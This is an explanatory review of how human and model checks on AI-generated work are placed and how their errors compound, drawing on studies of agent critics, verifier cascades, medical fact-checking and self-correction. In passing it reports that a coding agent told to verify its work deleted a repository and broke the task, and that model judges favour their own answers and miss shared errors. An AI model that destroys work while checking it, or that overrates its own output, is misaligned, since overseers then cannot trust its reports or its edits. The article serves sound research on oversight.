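# Human and Model Review of AI-Generated Work: How the Placement of Checks Affects Reliability

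## What counts as a check, where it can sit, and how its errors add up

Review of AI-generated work is the examination of something an AI system has made, such as a report, a computer program or a legal memo, before anyone relies on it. Language models write just as fluently when they are wrong as when they are right, so readers can't judge whether a draft is sound by its polish. The reviewer can be a person, a second model, a person helped by a model, or an ordinary program that recomputes the numbers. Review can happen once at the end or many times along the way. These choices affect how many errors reach the reader, and a badly chosen check can leave the work worse than no check would.

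A check is any step that examines work for errors before someone relies on it. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four language-model agents that writes financial reports. The Researcher pulls figures from a company's filings, the Analyst computes changes and ratios from those figures, the Writer turns the results into a few hundred words of prose, and the Reviewer checks the prose for internal consistency without seeing the filings. Suppose the Researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion when the filing has $63.1 billion. The Analyst calculates a yearly rise of 8.3% from the wrong number, and the Writer attributes the rise to supply chains. The Reviewer approves the report because the prose is internally consistent.

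### Who does the checking

A verifier judges whether the work is correct and does not change it. Given the Boeing draft and the filing, a good verifier answers "wrong" and stops. A repairer corrects the work. In the Boeing draft, it replaces $71.2 billion with $63.1 billion and, if thorough, recalculates the 8.3% and deletes the sentence about supply chains. A critic is a separate model that examines the work and returns its findings to the model that did the work, which then makes the repairs. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of critic for coding tasks. The critic starts in a fresh context, reads the task, and can open the files and run its own tests, but it may not modify anything.

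When one component finds errors and another fixes them, an error can be correctly identified but still not be fixed properly. Singh and Pawar put a program between their agents to compare each figure with the right one and attach a correction for the next agent to use. The program caught 266 wrong figures. In 87 of those cases, the next agent removed the wrong number without adding the right one, so the figure was missing from the report.

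A person may review or repair AI-generated work directly, a model may verify it with no person involved, or a model may assist a person, for instance by marking doubtful figures for an accountant to decide on. The phrase "human in the loop" does not distinguish between these. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that it also covers people who label data or give feedback, who may never check a particular piece of work. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Meet Human*, define oversight more narrowly, as a rule that takes the input, the machine's output and the person's expertise, and returns "accept" or "reject". They separate it from systems in which the person and the machine correct each other in turn. They also separate it from systems that assign each case to one or the other, where there is no check because whoever gets the case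 answers alone.

### Where a check can sit

Zhang and colleagues sort checks by when they intervene in an agent's work. Their scheme has four positions, and an audit after release is a fifth.

| Position | What happens | In the Boeing report |
|---|---|---|
| Before work starts | The first instructions tell the maker to check its own work | The prompt asks the Researcher to compare every figure with the filing |
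| During the work | A reminder arrives after a step or an edit | Once the Researcher has listed its figures, a message asks it to reread the filing |
| At completion | The system sends the maker back to check when it declares the work finished | The Writer hands in its draft and has to recheck the numbers |
| Before acceptance | A separate reviewer examines the work | A critic or an accountant opens the filing and compares |
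| After release | An auditor reconstructs how the work came about | Someone traces $71.2 billion back through the saved drafts |

In the first three rows, the maker checks its own work, and whatever led it to the wrong figure is still present. There is still a case for reminders. Zhang and colleagues found that their coding agents followed only 6.2 to 13.6% of editing rounds with any recognisable test before editing again. A check at completion can be a request or a gate, which the work cannot pass until the check gives the required result.

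The audit comes too late to protect the first readers, though it can protect later ones, and it depends on the records the developers kept. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public records of 24 systems that carry out scientific research with some autonomy. Developers had released the code for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces that an outsider would need to reproduce a run.

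In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing finished output is not enough for agents that act in many steps, because some errors never show in the output and some actions are irreversible. They want people to supervise the system while it runs. They acknowledge that this is difficult because an agent produces plans, tool calls and intermediate text faster than anyone can read them.

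### How researchers test a check

The most direct way to find out whether a reviewer notices errors is to plant known ones and count how many the reviewer flags. Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong figures in the material for 140 reports, changing dollar amounts by 15 to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Because they knew where every error was, they could count the misses, which nobody can do reliably with natural errors. However, planted errors may not resemble the ones that models make. Singh and Pawar concede that shifts below 5%, which they did not test, may be more common in some fields.

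A test made up only of faulty drafts also gives a perfect score to a reviewer who rejects everything. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) therefore pairs each altered case with a verified one. Lavinda gave ChatGPT a correct organic-chemistry result and five versions with intended deviations. When asked neutrally to evaluate them, the model caught three of the five deviations. It caught the other two after a follow-up message claimed that a teaching assistant had seen something wrong. In one of those two cases, it recognised that the units were wrong but kept a conclusion that held only for the wrong units, so noticing an error and repairing it need separate scores. The model also raised some speculative doubts about the correct result, though its calculation stayed right. Lavinda ran six conversations and graded them herself, unblinded, so the study demonstrates a method but gives no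 usable estimate of rates.

When tasks have reference answers, researchers can instead let the maker produce its own errors and grade the finished work. Zhang and colleagues ran seven coding models with and without each of 17 checking designs, on tasks that come with automatic graders. This measures whether the final product got better, which is what users care about, but it doesn't show how. A gain of five points could come from a check that catches many errors but damages some correct work, or from one that catches fewer errors and does no damage. The method also works only for tasks where someone has already worked out what counts as a right answer.

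Human reviewers also differ in skill, and drafts differ in difficulty. Randomly assigning which reviewers get a model's help deals with this, because a difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce can then be attributed to the help. That causal claim applies only to the arrangement tested, with those reviewers over that period, so a two-hour trial cannot show how they will perform in their sixth month. Zhang and colleagues used randomization in a more limited way for visual work such as playable games. Their raters compared a checked and an unchecked product side by side without knowing which was which, and the sides were assigned at random.

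An ablation removes one component of a system to see what it contributed. Singh and Pawar ran their chain with the comparing program after every agent, with the program only at the end, and without it. The shares of planted figures that survived into the final report were 16.2%, 58.4% and 60.7%, respectively. They conclude that timing matters more than method and say that their design isolates placement as the only variable, but the design also varied whether errors could be corrected. The program at the end could report an error, but nothing after it could make a correction, so the check could hardly affect the survival rate. The result is good evidence that detection without repair achieves nothing and that checks with repair between agents achieve a lot. It is still unknown how well a final check would work if it were followed by repair. Ablations also mislead when two components catch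 the same errors, because removing either one then seems to make no difference.

Of these methods, only observation of deployed systems shows how reviewers behave on an ordinary working day. Mitchell and colleagues draw on such accounts to describe what they call approval fatigue: people who must repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. But a deployed system has no list of the true errors, so a log with very few flags could come from an excellent maker or from a reviewer who has stopped reading.

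### The arithmetic of one imperfect check

Four rates describe how a check performs. The catch rate *c* is the share of errors that it flags, and the fix rate *r* is the share of those flagged errors that are then corrected. The false-alarm rate *f* is the share of correct work that it flags. The breakage rate *b* is the share of false alarms whose "correction" damages the work. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026), a company's study of its own business agent, combines the four rates into one formula.

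Let *p* be the chance that a step is right without any check. After the check, the step can be right in two ways. Either it was right all along and the check did not spoil it; spoiling takes a false alarm and then a damaging correction, which has probability *fb*, so this route contributes *p*(1 − *fb*). Or the step was wrong, the check flagged it and the repair worked, which contributes (1 − *p*)*cr*. Together:

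*p′* = *p*(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *p*)*cr*

Subtracting *p* from both sides leaves the gain, (1 − *p*)*cr* − *pfb*. The check helps exactly when

(1 − *p*)*cr* > *pfb*

or, dividing through, when *cr*/*fb* is larger than *p*/(1 − *p*). The left side compares how often the check mends a wrong step with how often it ruins a right one. The right side is the odds that the step was fine to begin with. A check on work that is nearly always right must therefore be very careful about false alarms, because it has few errors to mend and a great deal of good work to spoil.

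If a report needs ten steps, each right with probability 0.95, and one wrong step makes the whole report wrong, the unchecked report is right with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.60. Checking each step with *c* = 0.6, *r* = 0.8, *f* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.2 raises its probability of being right to 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.48 = 0.9645, and the report's to 0.70. If the same check instead runs once on the finished report, with the same rates, *p* is the whole report's 0.60, and the report is right with probability 0.79 after the check. The table compares this check with a poor one, which has *c* = 0.3, *r* = 0.5, *f* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.3.

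| | No check | After each of ten steps | Once, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good check | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Poor check | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.62 |

One good check on the finished report beats ten checks along the way mostly because of false alarms, since checking every step gives the check ten chances to ruin correct work. With no false alarms, the step-by-step version would reach 0.77. The rest of the difference comes from an assumption that favors the single check. The formula treats the finished report as one item, so one successful repair clears it however many errors it has, and about a fifth of the faulty reports here have more than one.

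The poor check cuts reliability from 0.60 to 0.35 when used at every step, but helps a little when used once at the end. Its rates are the same in both places, and it is 2.5 times as likely to fix a wrong item as to break a right one. A check improves reliability only if that ratio is higher than the odds that the item is right. Those odds are about 1.5 to 1 for the whole report, so the poor check helps there, but they are 19 to 1 for a single step, where it does harm. For the same reason, even the good check starts to do harm once the steps are right more than about 98% of the time. A team that upgrades the maker and keeps the old check may pass that threshold without noticing.

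Checking can break the work being checked. In one coding task that Zhang and colleagues describe, an agent instructed to verify its work deleted a repository to prepare for another test. This also deleted a component that the task required, and the agent's reconstruction failed. The same model passed without the instructions.

### When a late check loses its lead

The 0.79 figure assumes that the final check keeps its rates of finding and fixing errors. If *cr* falls from 0.48 to below about 0.26, the final check no longer outperforms step-by-step checking. Whether to check early or late therefore depends on whether errors can still be found and fixed in the finished work.

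Errors do get harder to find further down the chain. In the part of their study without corrections, Singh and Pawar asked GPT-4o, by now an old model, to spot suspicious claims in each agent's output without seeing the filings. It flagged 72.0% of the planted errors in the Researcher's output and 50.9% in the final report. For a program that compared the text with the correct figures, the rate fell from 91.9% to 67.1%. They also report a much steeper decline, from 75.4% to 51.7% to 10.7%, across the three successive checks in their corrected chain, and conclude that a check just before the Reviewer is hardly worthwhile. That decline is partly an artefact, because the percentages count all 346 planted errors, including those that an earlier check had already removed. Only about a quarter of the wrong figures were still in the text when the last check ran, and it found roughly two fifths of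 them.

If the good check's catch rate fell in the same proportion as GPT-4o's, from 0.60 to about 0.42, one final check would still give 0.73, compared with 0.70 for ten. Checking every step would do better only if the fix rate also dropped, from 0.8 to below about 0.61. The better placement therefore depends on how often errors caught late can be fixed, and there is less evidence on that.

Late repair is probably harder. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that the first step that looks wrong may only reveal an earlier mistake. A reviewer who finds the supply-chain sentence suspicious may rewrite that sentence and leave the $71.2 billion figure unchanged. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), a study of the working that models write out before they answer, reports that checks during reasoning do correct errors, and that the corrected steps are more likely than the originals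 to contribute to a right answer. Earlier studies that it cites found that once a model has an answer, checking mostly ends in restating that answer, right or wrong. In *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026), a computer algebra program tested each expression as the model wrote it and pointed out mistakes immediately. Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points, with 6 to 7% more text. The gain is modest, and it comes from a field where a program can tell in milliseconds whether an expression is correct.

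The formula also assumes that the steps are independent and that the rates stay constant. The Boeing report violates the first assumption, because the Analyst's result can be wrong even when its arithmetic is flawless. Approval fatigue violates the second, because a person's catch rate at the two-hundredth approval may differ from the rate measured in a trial with twenty. Dastidar's formula implies that checking each step helps more as the chain gets longer, but he says his data do not test this cleanly.

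### Two checks that miss the same errors

If one check catches 60% of errors, it seems that a second one like it should catch 60% of the remainder, for 84% in all. That holds only if the two miss errors independently. If they miss exactly the same ones, the second adds nothing. In between, for two checks with the same catch rate, the share of errors that both miss is

(1 − *c*)² + *ρc*(1 − *c*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between their verdicts on wrong work: 0 for independent checks, 1 for identical ones. With *c* = 0.6 and *ρ* = 0.5 the pair misses 28% and catches 72%. The second check has brought 12 points where its own catch rate promised 24.

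Real models also tend to miss the same errors. Singh and Pawar had several models look for the planted errors in the Researcher's output. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 72.5% and DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 75.7%. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 23 of the 346 errors, but both missed 45. DeepSeek caught 53% of the errors that Gemini missed. The wrong dollar amounts were mostly plausible for a company of that size, and a model that sees only the text can do little to tell that a plausible number is wrong. Repeating one tool in the same chain did even worse. The first comparing program missed 85 errors, and two later copies of it caught a total of 5 of those.

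Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates how accurate the released answers are when a system releases an answer only if every verifier in a series accepts it. Some errors are more likely than others to fool a given kind of verifier. These errors make up a larger share of what gets past the first verifier, so the errors that reach later verifiers are harder to catch. In Han's example, half the initial answers are wrong, each verifier misses 30% of errors, and the correlation between their misses is 0.3. With two verifiers, 86.7% of released answers are correct, compared with 91.7% if the misses were independent. With ten, the figures are 98.2% and 99.9994%. That difference is less than two percentage points, but it means about three thousand times as many wrong answers as an operator who assumed independence would expect. These figures are calculated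 from assumed values, not measured.

Han also shows two limits on what adding verifiers can achieve. First, if some errors pass every verifier every time, reliability has a ceiling. When half the answers are wrong at the start and a tenth of those errors always pass, no number of verifiers can get the released work above 91% correct. Second, verifiers also reject right answers. A single verifier that accepts 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones improves the released work. But if hardly any right answers are of the sort that nearly always passes, a long enough row of these verifiers will remove right answers faster than it removes the wrong ones most likely to pass, and the released work will get worse.

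Much of the evidence on shared errors comes from models that vote rather than check work in sequence, but shared errors weaken both arrangements. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority judgment of a hundred people. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. By Kohli's formula, two of these judges with the average correlation are equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4%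 of the time. In a constructed test in *VStress* (2026), taking the majority of five repeated checks raised balanced accuracy (the average of the scores on right and on wrong items) by 11 points when the checks' errors were independent. As the errors became more dependent, the gain shrank steadily until the majority scored about one point below a single check.

Choosing the second model from another company helps less than it might seem to. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Models from the same company overlapped more, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even across companies. Changing the form of the work helps somewhat. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications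 via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translate a programming task into a formal specification. Pairs of wrong specifications had the same wrong meaning in 25.2% of cases when both were in the same formal language, and in 21.9% when they were in different ones. On a second set of tasks, the figures were 10.1% and 5.7%.

A person who assists a model or reviews work after it is not automatically independent of it either. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on anchoring, which is people's tendency to agree with a machine's decision if they see it before forming their own. An accountant who first reads that a model found no problem in the Boeing draft is a weaker second check than one who reads the filing first.

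Giving checks different evidence seems to help more than using a different model. In the Researcher's output, GPT-4o without the filings and the program with the right figures together caught 97.7% of the planted errors, exactly the rate expected if their misses were independent. That rate overstates what a working system would achieve, because the program had answers that no such system would have. In the final report, the same two checks together caught 76.3%, compared with the 84% expected if their misses were independent.

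## When a model checks the work

A second check adds most when it brings evidence the first one lacked. In programming, a checking model can produce such evidence by running the program instead of only reading it. Zhang and colleagues compared 17 ways of arranging a check on programming work, using seven coding models from five developers.

### Seventeen designs for coding agents

Two of the designs start with an instruction to run the work and look at the result, one in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the other in the user's request. Three send a reminder during the work, either every third turn or after each edit. Eight send a message when the agent declares that it has finished. The mildest message asks the agent to reread its changes. The harshest says that an automated verification pass has found the task incomplete, although no such pass has taken place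 and the agent gets the message whether its work is right or wrong.

The last four designs use a critic, which sees the agent's changes as well as the task and the files. The critic is instructed to list what the task requires and test each requirement by running something, because finding no problems by reading the work doesn't prove that it is correct. If the critic objects, the agent receives its findings and submits a revision, which the system accepts without another review. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus served as the critic throughout.

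Two of the benchmarks have automatic graders. Terminal-Bench consists of jobs that an agent does at a command line, such as setting up a web server, and SWE-bench Verified consists of real bugs from open-source software. Zhang and colleagues planned for each model to attempt each task three times. Without an added check, the models solved an average of 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks. They measure cost as the price of all the text that the worker and the critic process, including revisions, and express it as a multiple of the price of an unchecked run.

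The table gives the range of average changes in accuracy within each group of designs, in percentage points, with the cost beside it.

| Group | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Cost, Terminal-Bench | Cost, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03–1.08× | 0.93–0.94× |
| Reminders | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12× | 0.85–0.89× |
| Completion gates | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76× (rejections) | 1.48–1.56× (rejections) |
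| Independent review | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25× | 1.00–1.04× |

On Terminal-Bench, review by a critic clearly beats gates. On SWE-bench, the best review design barely beats the best gate, but the gate adds about half the price of a run, while the review adds almost nothing. Gates are expensive because they send the worker back every time. After a false rejection in the user's name, the agents took a median of 12 to 19 further steps on Terminal-Bench, depending on the model. The critic sends the worker back only when it objects, and its output costs less than a quarter as much as that of the two large Qwen workers. That advantage depends on the worker, since the output of DeepSeek V4-Flash, the cheapest of the seven, costs a quarter as much as the critic's.

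The false rejections act as a check that flags everything, so the catch rate and false-alarm rate are both 100%. By the reliability formula, such a check helps only if agents seldom spoil good work when told to continue. Average accuracy rose by 2.1 to 6.2 points, so the agents evidently repaired more work than they spoiled.

In one task, MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a search pattern for dates in log lines that also contain an IP address. The pattern passed all 39 of the model's own final tests but missed dates that came before the address. In a run with review, the critic tried such a line and reported the miss, and the model repaired the pattern. In another run, a false rejection led the model to find the same fault by itself.

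Self-checks are weaker when the agent has overlooked a requirement, because the agent doesn't test for it. After a reminder, Kimi-K2.7-Code confirmed that a document compiled but didn't notice that its own edits had swapped in words the task did not allow. DeepSeek V4-Flash confirmed that a database query gave the right output but missed the required speed.

The larger gains with the critic could have several causes, because it differs from a self-checking agent in several ways. The critic is another model, starts with a fresh context, has much longer instructions, and hands over specific findings. No design gave the worker's own model a fresh context and the critic's instructions. The comparison therefore supports using these features together, but it does not show how much a different model contributes to the gains.

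### Single models and the averages

Many of the designs helped some models and hurt others. On SWE-bench, an instruction in the system prompt raised MiniMax-M2.5's score by 12.6 points and lowered Qwen3.8-Max's by 2.3. On Terminal-Bench, an automated request to run and check the finished work raised Qwen3.8-Max's score by 12.0 points and lowered DeepSeek V4-Flash's by 10.7.

The averages for review also depend on individual models. Kimi-K2.7-Code gained 13.8 to 20.7 points from the four review designs on SWE-bench, the largest gain under each of them. Without Kimi, the four designs average between +1.9 and +4.8 points, while the best gate, a false rejection that can arrive before time runs out, averages +6.7. For the other six models on that benchmark, the argument for a critic is that it costs less. The Terminal-Bench result is more consistent across models, as all seven improved when the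 critic could see the agent's whole working session.

The third benchmark showed a similar pattern. It had human raters blindly judge 18 visual and interactive tasks, such as games and 3D scenes. Across the four review designs, wins for the reviewed product exceeded losses by 13.2 to 23.8 percentage points, compared with −3.2 to +2.7 for the self-checks. But one model, Qwen3.8-Max, scored between +71 and +92. The other six averaged about +4 to +13, which still favors review, but by a much smaller margin.

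Chance also affects these figures. On the two coding benchmarks, the outcome of one run changes a model's score by a little over a point, so a change of three or four points for a single model reflects the outcomes of about three runs.

Zhang and colleagues also chose the tasks so that effects would be visible. After a trial with four of the seven models, they picked 31 of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks to balance those the models usually solved, sometimes solved and usually failed. For SWE-bench, they began with 30 tasks and, after seeing the unchecked results, adjusted the set to include both tasks with room for improvement and tasks where a check could make the result worse. The gains could well be smaller on the full benchmarks. No design had a human reviewer, so the study compares the model critic only with the agent's checks on itself and gives no reason to prefer the critic to a programmer.

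### What the critic should see

A record of the agent's full session can show a critic where the agent skipped a test or guessed at what the task meant. It also contains the agent's reasons for believing the work is right, which might persuade the critic. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving some critics only the changes and others the full session, including the agent's reasoning and actions. They also varied the instructions, telling some critics to build their list of tests from the task alone and others to try to disprove each of the agent's claims as well.

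| What the critic saw | Starting point | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Task | +6.9 | +6.6 |
| Changes | Agent's claims as well | +5.9 | +5.1 |
| Full session | Task | +9.5 | +3.9 |
| Full session | Agent's claims as well | +8.4 | +6.1 |

Giving the critic the full session helped by about 2.5 points on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench it helped slightly with one set of instructions and hurt with the other, and on the visual tasks the critics that saw only the changes did better. Attention to the agent's claims lowered the gain by 1.0 to 1.5 points in three of the four comparisons and raised it by 2.2 in the fourth. Differences this small are weak evidence, and one comparison is uneven because Zhang and colleagues measured the +5.9 gain from a starting accuracy of 56.8%, while the other three Terminal-Bench gains start from 55.1%. They recommend giving the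 critic the task and the changes, since the full session raises the critic's cost by 29 to 43% on the coding benchmarks without reliably improving results.

These results do not show whether the agent's claims can mislead a critic, because every version of the instructions warned the critic not to trust the agent. Without that warning, a critic might do worse when the agent says that all tests passed, but none of the designs included this condition.

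Additional reviews helped a little more. On Terminal-Bench, one review by one critic gave 62.7% accuracy at $0.47 per run. Four successive rounds reached 66.1% at $0.77, and four critics working in parallel reached 65.8% at $0.62. Parallel review cost less than successive rounds because the agent received all the findings together before revising. Most of the gain from extra rounds came with the second, but results varied by model. Qwen3.7-Max rose from 59.5% to 70.2%, while Kimi-K2.7-Code fell from 60.7% to 58.3%.

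### A spreadsheet verifier that seldom objects

The coding agents failed often enough that a critic had many errors to fix, but Dastidar tested a check on an agent that was already right about nine times in ten. He is the founder and chief executive of Leni, the company that develops the agent, and nobody outside the company has replicated his results.

The agent solved 91.25% of 400 spreadsheet tasks, compared with 80.25% for Claude Opus 4.6, the model it runs on. Dastidar attributes 9.5 of these 11 points to better instructions and the surrounding software, and 1.5 to verification. The 80.25% comes from a public leaderboard where the model ran with a three-line prompt, so the 9.5 points also include the effect of anything else that differed between the two set-ups.

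The agent writes formulas into a workbook without seeing their results, so a spreadsheet program first recalculates the saved file. A small model trained for this job then compares the results with the task and flags discrepancies, and Opus corrects the workbook. This loop runs at most twice.

The check ran on 397 tasks, and 40 of the workbooks had errors. The verifier flagged 8 of the 40, a catch rate of 0.20, and the agent repaired 6 of those 8, a fix rate of 0.75. The verifier raised no false alarms on the 357 correct workbooks. Dastidar estimates that a verifier that caught every error could add as much as 8 points, while perfect repair of the errors it already catches would add at most half a point.

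The gain of 1.5 points is smaller than the critic's 5.9 to 9.5 on Terminal-Bench, but the critic had about four times as many errors to find. Unchecked Terminal-Bench work was wrong 45% of the time. The reliability formula gives a gain of 6.7 points for a verifier that checks work with that error rate and has the same catch and fix rates as the one that gained 1.5 points. The larger gain on code therefore doesn't show that the critic was better at finding errors.

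Leni also tried having Opus check its own workbooks instead of using the small model. The number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. On a separate set of 100 questions with invented premises, the same kind of swap lowered the share of premises the system correctly rejected by 4 to 5 percentage points. Dastidar concludes that the check's value depends on the observer being independent and specialized. The small model was both, so the effects of the two qualities can't be separated using his figures. He acknowledges that separating them would require a third arm, with an untrained general model from another provider, and that the swaps were single internal runs. The difference of four tasks in 400 is too small to settle the question, but it is enough to justify running that experiment.

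### False refutations in cardiology

The spreadsheet verifier could look at recalculated numbers, but a verifier that has to judge whether a passage contradicts a sentence makes a different mix of errors. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) reports an audit of every refutation that such a verifier issued on its first pass through a set of medical answers. The European Society of Cardiology (ESC) guidelines are full of exact thresholds and graded recommendations, so a claim about them is usually either right or wrong.

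GPT-5.4 first answered each of 160 questions from memory. GPT-4.1-mini, a cheaper model, split the answer into single claims, compared the general ones with up to five passages retrieved from the guidelines, and labeled each claim supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the refuted claims and GPT-4.1-mini repeated the check, for up to three rounds of correction. The experiment ran each question three times with each of four retrieval methods, for a total of 1,920 runs.

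On the first pass, the verifier refuted 606 claims, of which 160 were distinct, because the same claim often came up in several runs. The auditors compared each with the guidelines and gave it one of four labels.

| Label | Meaning | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination | The claim contradicts the guideline | 284 |
| Verifier error | The claim agrees with the guideline, but the verifier refuted it | 235 |
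| Cross-source | The claim is right by another source, and the guideline does not directly contradict it | 50 |
| Version mismatch | The claim follows a different edition of the guideline | 37 |

Only 47% of the verifier's refutations concerned real hallucinations, and the share ranged from 44.7% to 50.6% depending on how the system retrieved its passages. Counting every refutation as an error would have roughly doubled the number of hallucinations reported.

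The labels may slightly understate the verifier's accuracy. An internist reviewed the candidates for the first label and moved three of 62 distinct claims to another. The other labels did not get the same review. When Masimov and colleagues later asked GPT-5.4 to judge the same claims with the same passages, it agreed with the verifier on 113 of the 235 "verifier errors". If the verifier was right about some of those, more than 47% of its refutations were correct.

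False refutations do harm because the rewriting model acts on them. If the verifier marks a correct threshold as wrong, the model may change the threshold or weaken the sentence until the verifier accepts it. Of 75 distinct claims that the verifier had wrongly refuted, 15 became false in the rewriting. The rewriting also cleanly corrected 38 of the 59 distinct hallucinations, so it fixed about five claims for every two it made false.

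When the loop ended, the verifier still refuted 76 claims in the final answers. Of these, 27 were not errors. The corrections had introduced 17 of the 49 real errors (35%).

Masimov and colleagues report that only 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, and that the system cuts hallucinated content roughly tenfold. Both figures leave out errors that the verifier had accepted. To estimate those, the internist judged 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts and found five wrong. After weighting for how they drew the sample, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims are wrong, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 6.7%. That implies about 450 errors in the 14,274 accepted claims, or roughly one for every four answers. The first pass had caught 284, which would be about 39% of all the wrong claims, though the interval is consistent with anything from 23 to 75%.

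All five wrong claims were close to correct. Two misstated the same heart-rate threshold, giving 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. Masimov and colleagues estimate that a checker comparing only numbers and the wording of recommendations would have caught four of the five. A second opinion from GPT-5.4 also helped locate the errors. Of the 11 accepted claims it disputed, 3 were wrong, compared with 2 of 89 it did not dispute.

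They also recommend running the whole process three times. A single run flagged 36 to 41% of the 59 known hallucinations, and three runs together flagged 71 to 80%. However, each run seems to have started from a newly written answer, so some of the hallucinations that a run "missed" may not have been in its answer. If so, repetition would improve the catch rate less than these figures suggest.

### Why a model misses its own errors

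In 2023, researchers disagreed about whether a model can correct itself. Methods such as Self-Refine had a model criticize and rewrite its own output, and their developers reported gains on some tasks. Huang and colleagues replied that models largely could not correct their own reasoning without outside information. The models in those experiments are long out of date, and later researchers have studied the narrower question of why a model misses an error in its own text that it would catch in someone else's.

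*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) gave models identical errors, presented sometimes as their own output and sometimes as outside text. Models corrected fewer of the errors presented as their own, a shortfall the paper calls the blind spot and measured at 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports an average blind spot of 64.5% for 14 open models, and says that appending "Wait" to the output reduced it by 89.3%. The models evidently could correct many of these errors but did not until interrupted. That may be why a false rejection can work on a coding agent, though newer models may have a smaller blind spot.

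An interruption can't help when the model does not know the right answer. Kim and colleagues showed that this ignorance also affects how a model grades other models. They used a strong model as the judge and treated its own answers as the answer key. When the judge and another model had made the same mistake, the judge marked it as correct. Judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, and some of them did so markedly for models from their own company. They also underrated stronger models, because they rejected right answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. A critic can avoid this problem by running the work. Qwen3.7-Plus could improve the work of larger coding models because a failed test is evidence whether or not the critic could have written the program.

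Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how much shared errors reduce the benefit of model checks. They had 21 models answer questions from nine benchmarks and judge their own and one another's answers. Verifier gain is the increase in accuracy expected if a system keeps asking for new answers until the verifier accepts one. If a model is right 60% of the time and 75% of its accepted answers are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were smallest when a model judged its own answers, somewhat larger when it judged those of another model in its family, and largest when it judged those of a model from a different family. They were also larger in mathematics and logic than in tasks that depend on recalling facts.

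As models got more accurate at answering questions, they became more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and from other models in their family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Lu and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that models favor solutions that resemble their own reasoning. The other is that newer models already check their work while answering, which leaves little for a separate self-check to find. Words such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1 to 2% from two older families.

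The second explanation also predicts the growing acceptance of wrong answers. If a model has already removed the errors it can recognize, the errors left are ones it cannot recognize, so it will accept them even if it has no bias toward its own work. The practical advice is the same under both explanations, but training could perhaps remove a bias, whereas a gap in knowledge requires outside evidence.

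Self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own output too highly, is also difficult to measure. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) describes early studies that found models favored their own answers, and later ones that used human judgments or answer keys to separate bias from cases where the model's own answer was better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adds that models tend to get hard questions wrong, and that a judge may choose almost at random on those questions, which can look like a preference for its own wrong answer. The paper tests for this by replacing that answer with a wrong answer from a different model and checking whether the judge favors it less. It finds that judges' uncertainty accounted for part of the self-preference reported in earlier studies.

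The remaining bias differs from model to model. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own output, and that GPT and Claude judges also favored their own model families. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own output. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that handle both images and text, every judge favored its own output, Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly and GPT-4o only a little.

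*Structured but Fragile* (2026) seems to contradict this. Four models judged plans for defending computer networks, with the labels swapped so that the plan marked "Claude" was really ChatGPT's. Across 108 comparisons, the models showed no average preference for the plan that carried their own name. This suggests that a name alone does not sway these judges. They may still favor the style or reasoning of their own work, and hiding the author's name would not prevent that.

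If a critic's usefulness depended mainly on whether it came from the same model family as the worker, the Qwen critic should have helped the two Qwen workers least. On SWE-bench, their gains from review were mostly below average, but on Terminal-Bench their gains were above average under all four review designs. Both workers also gained more than most from checking their own work on Terminal-Bench, so their results there may be due more to the tasks than to the critic.

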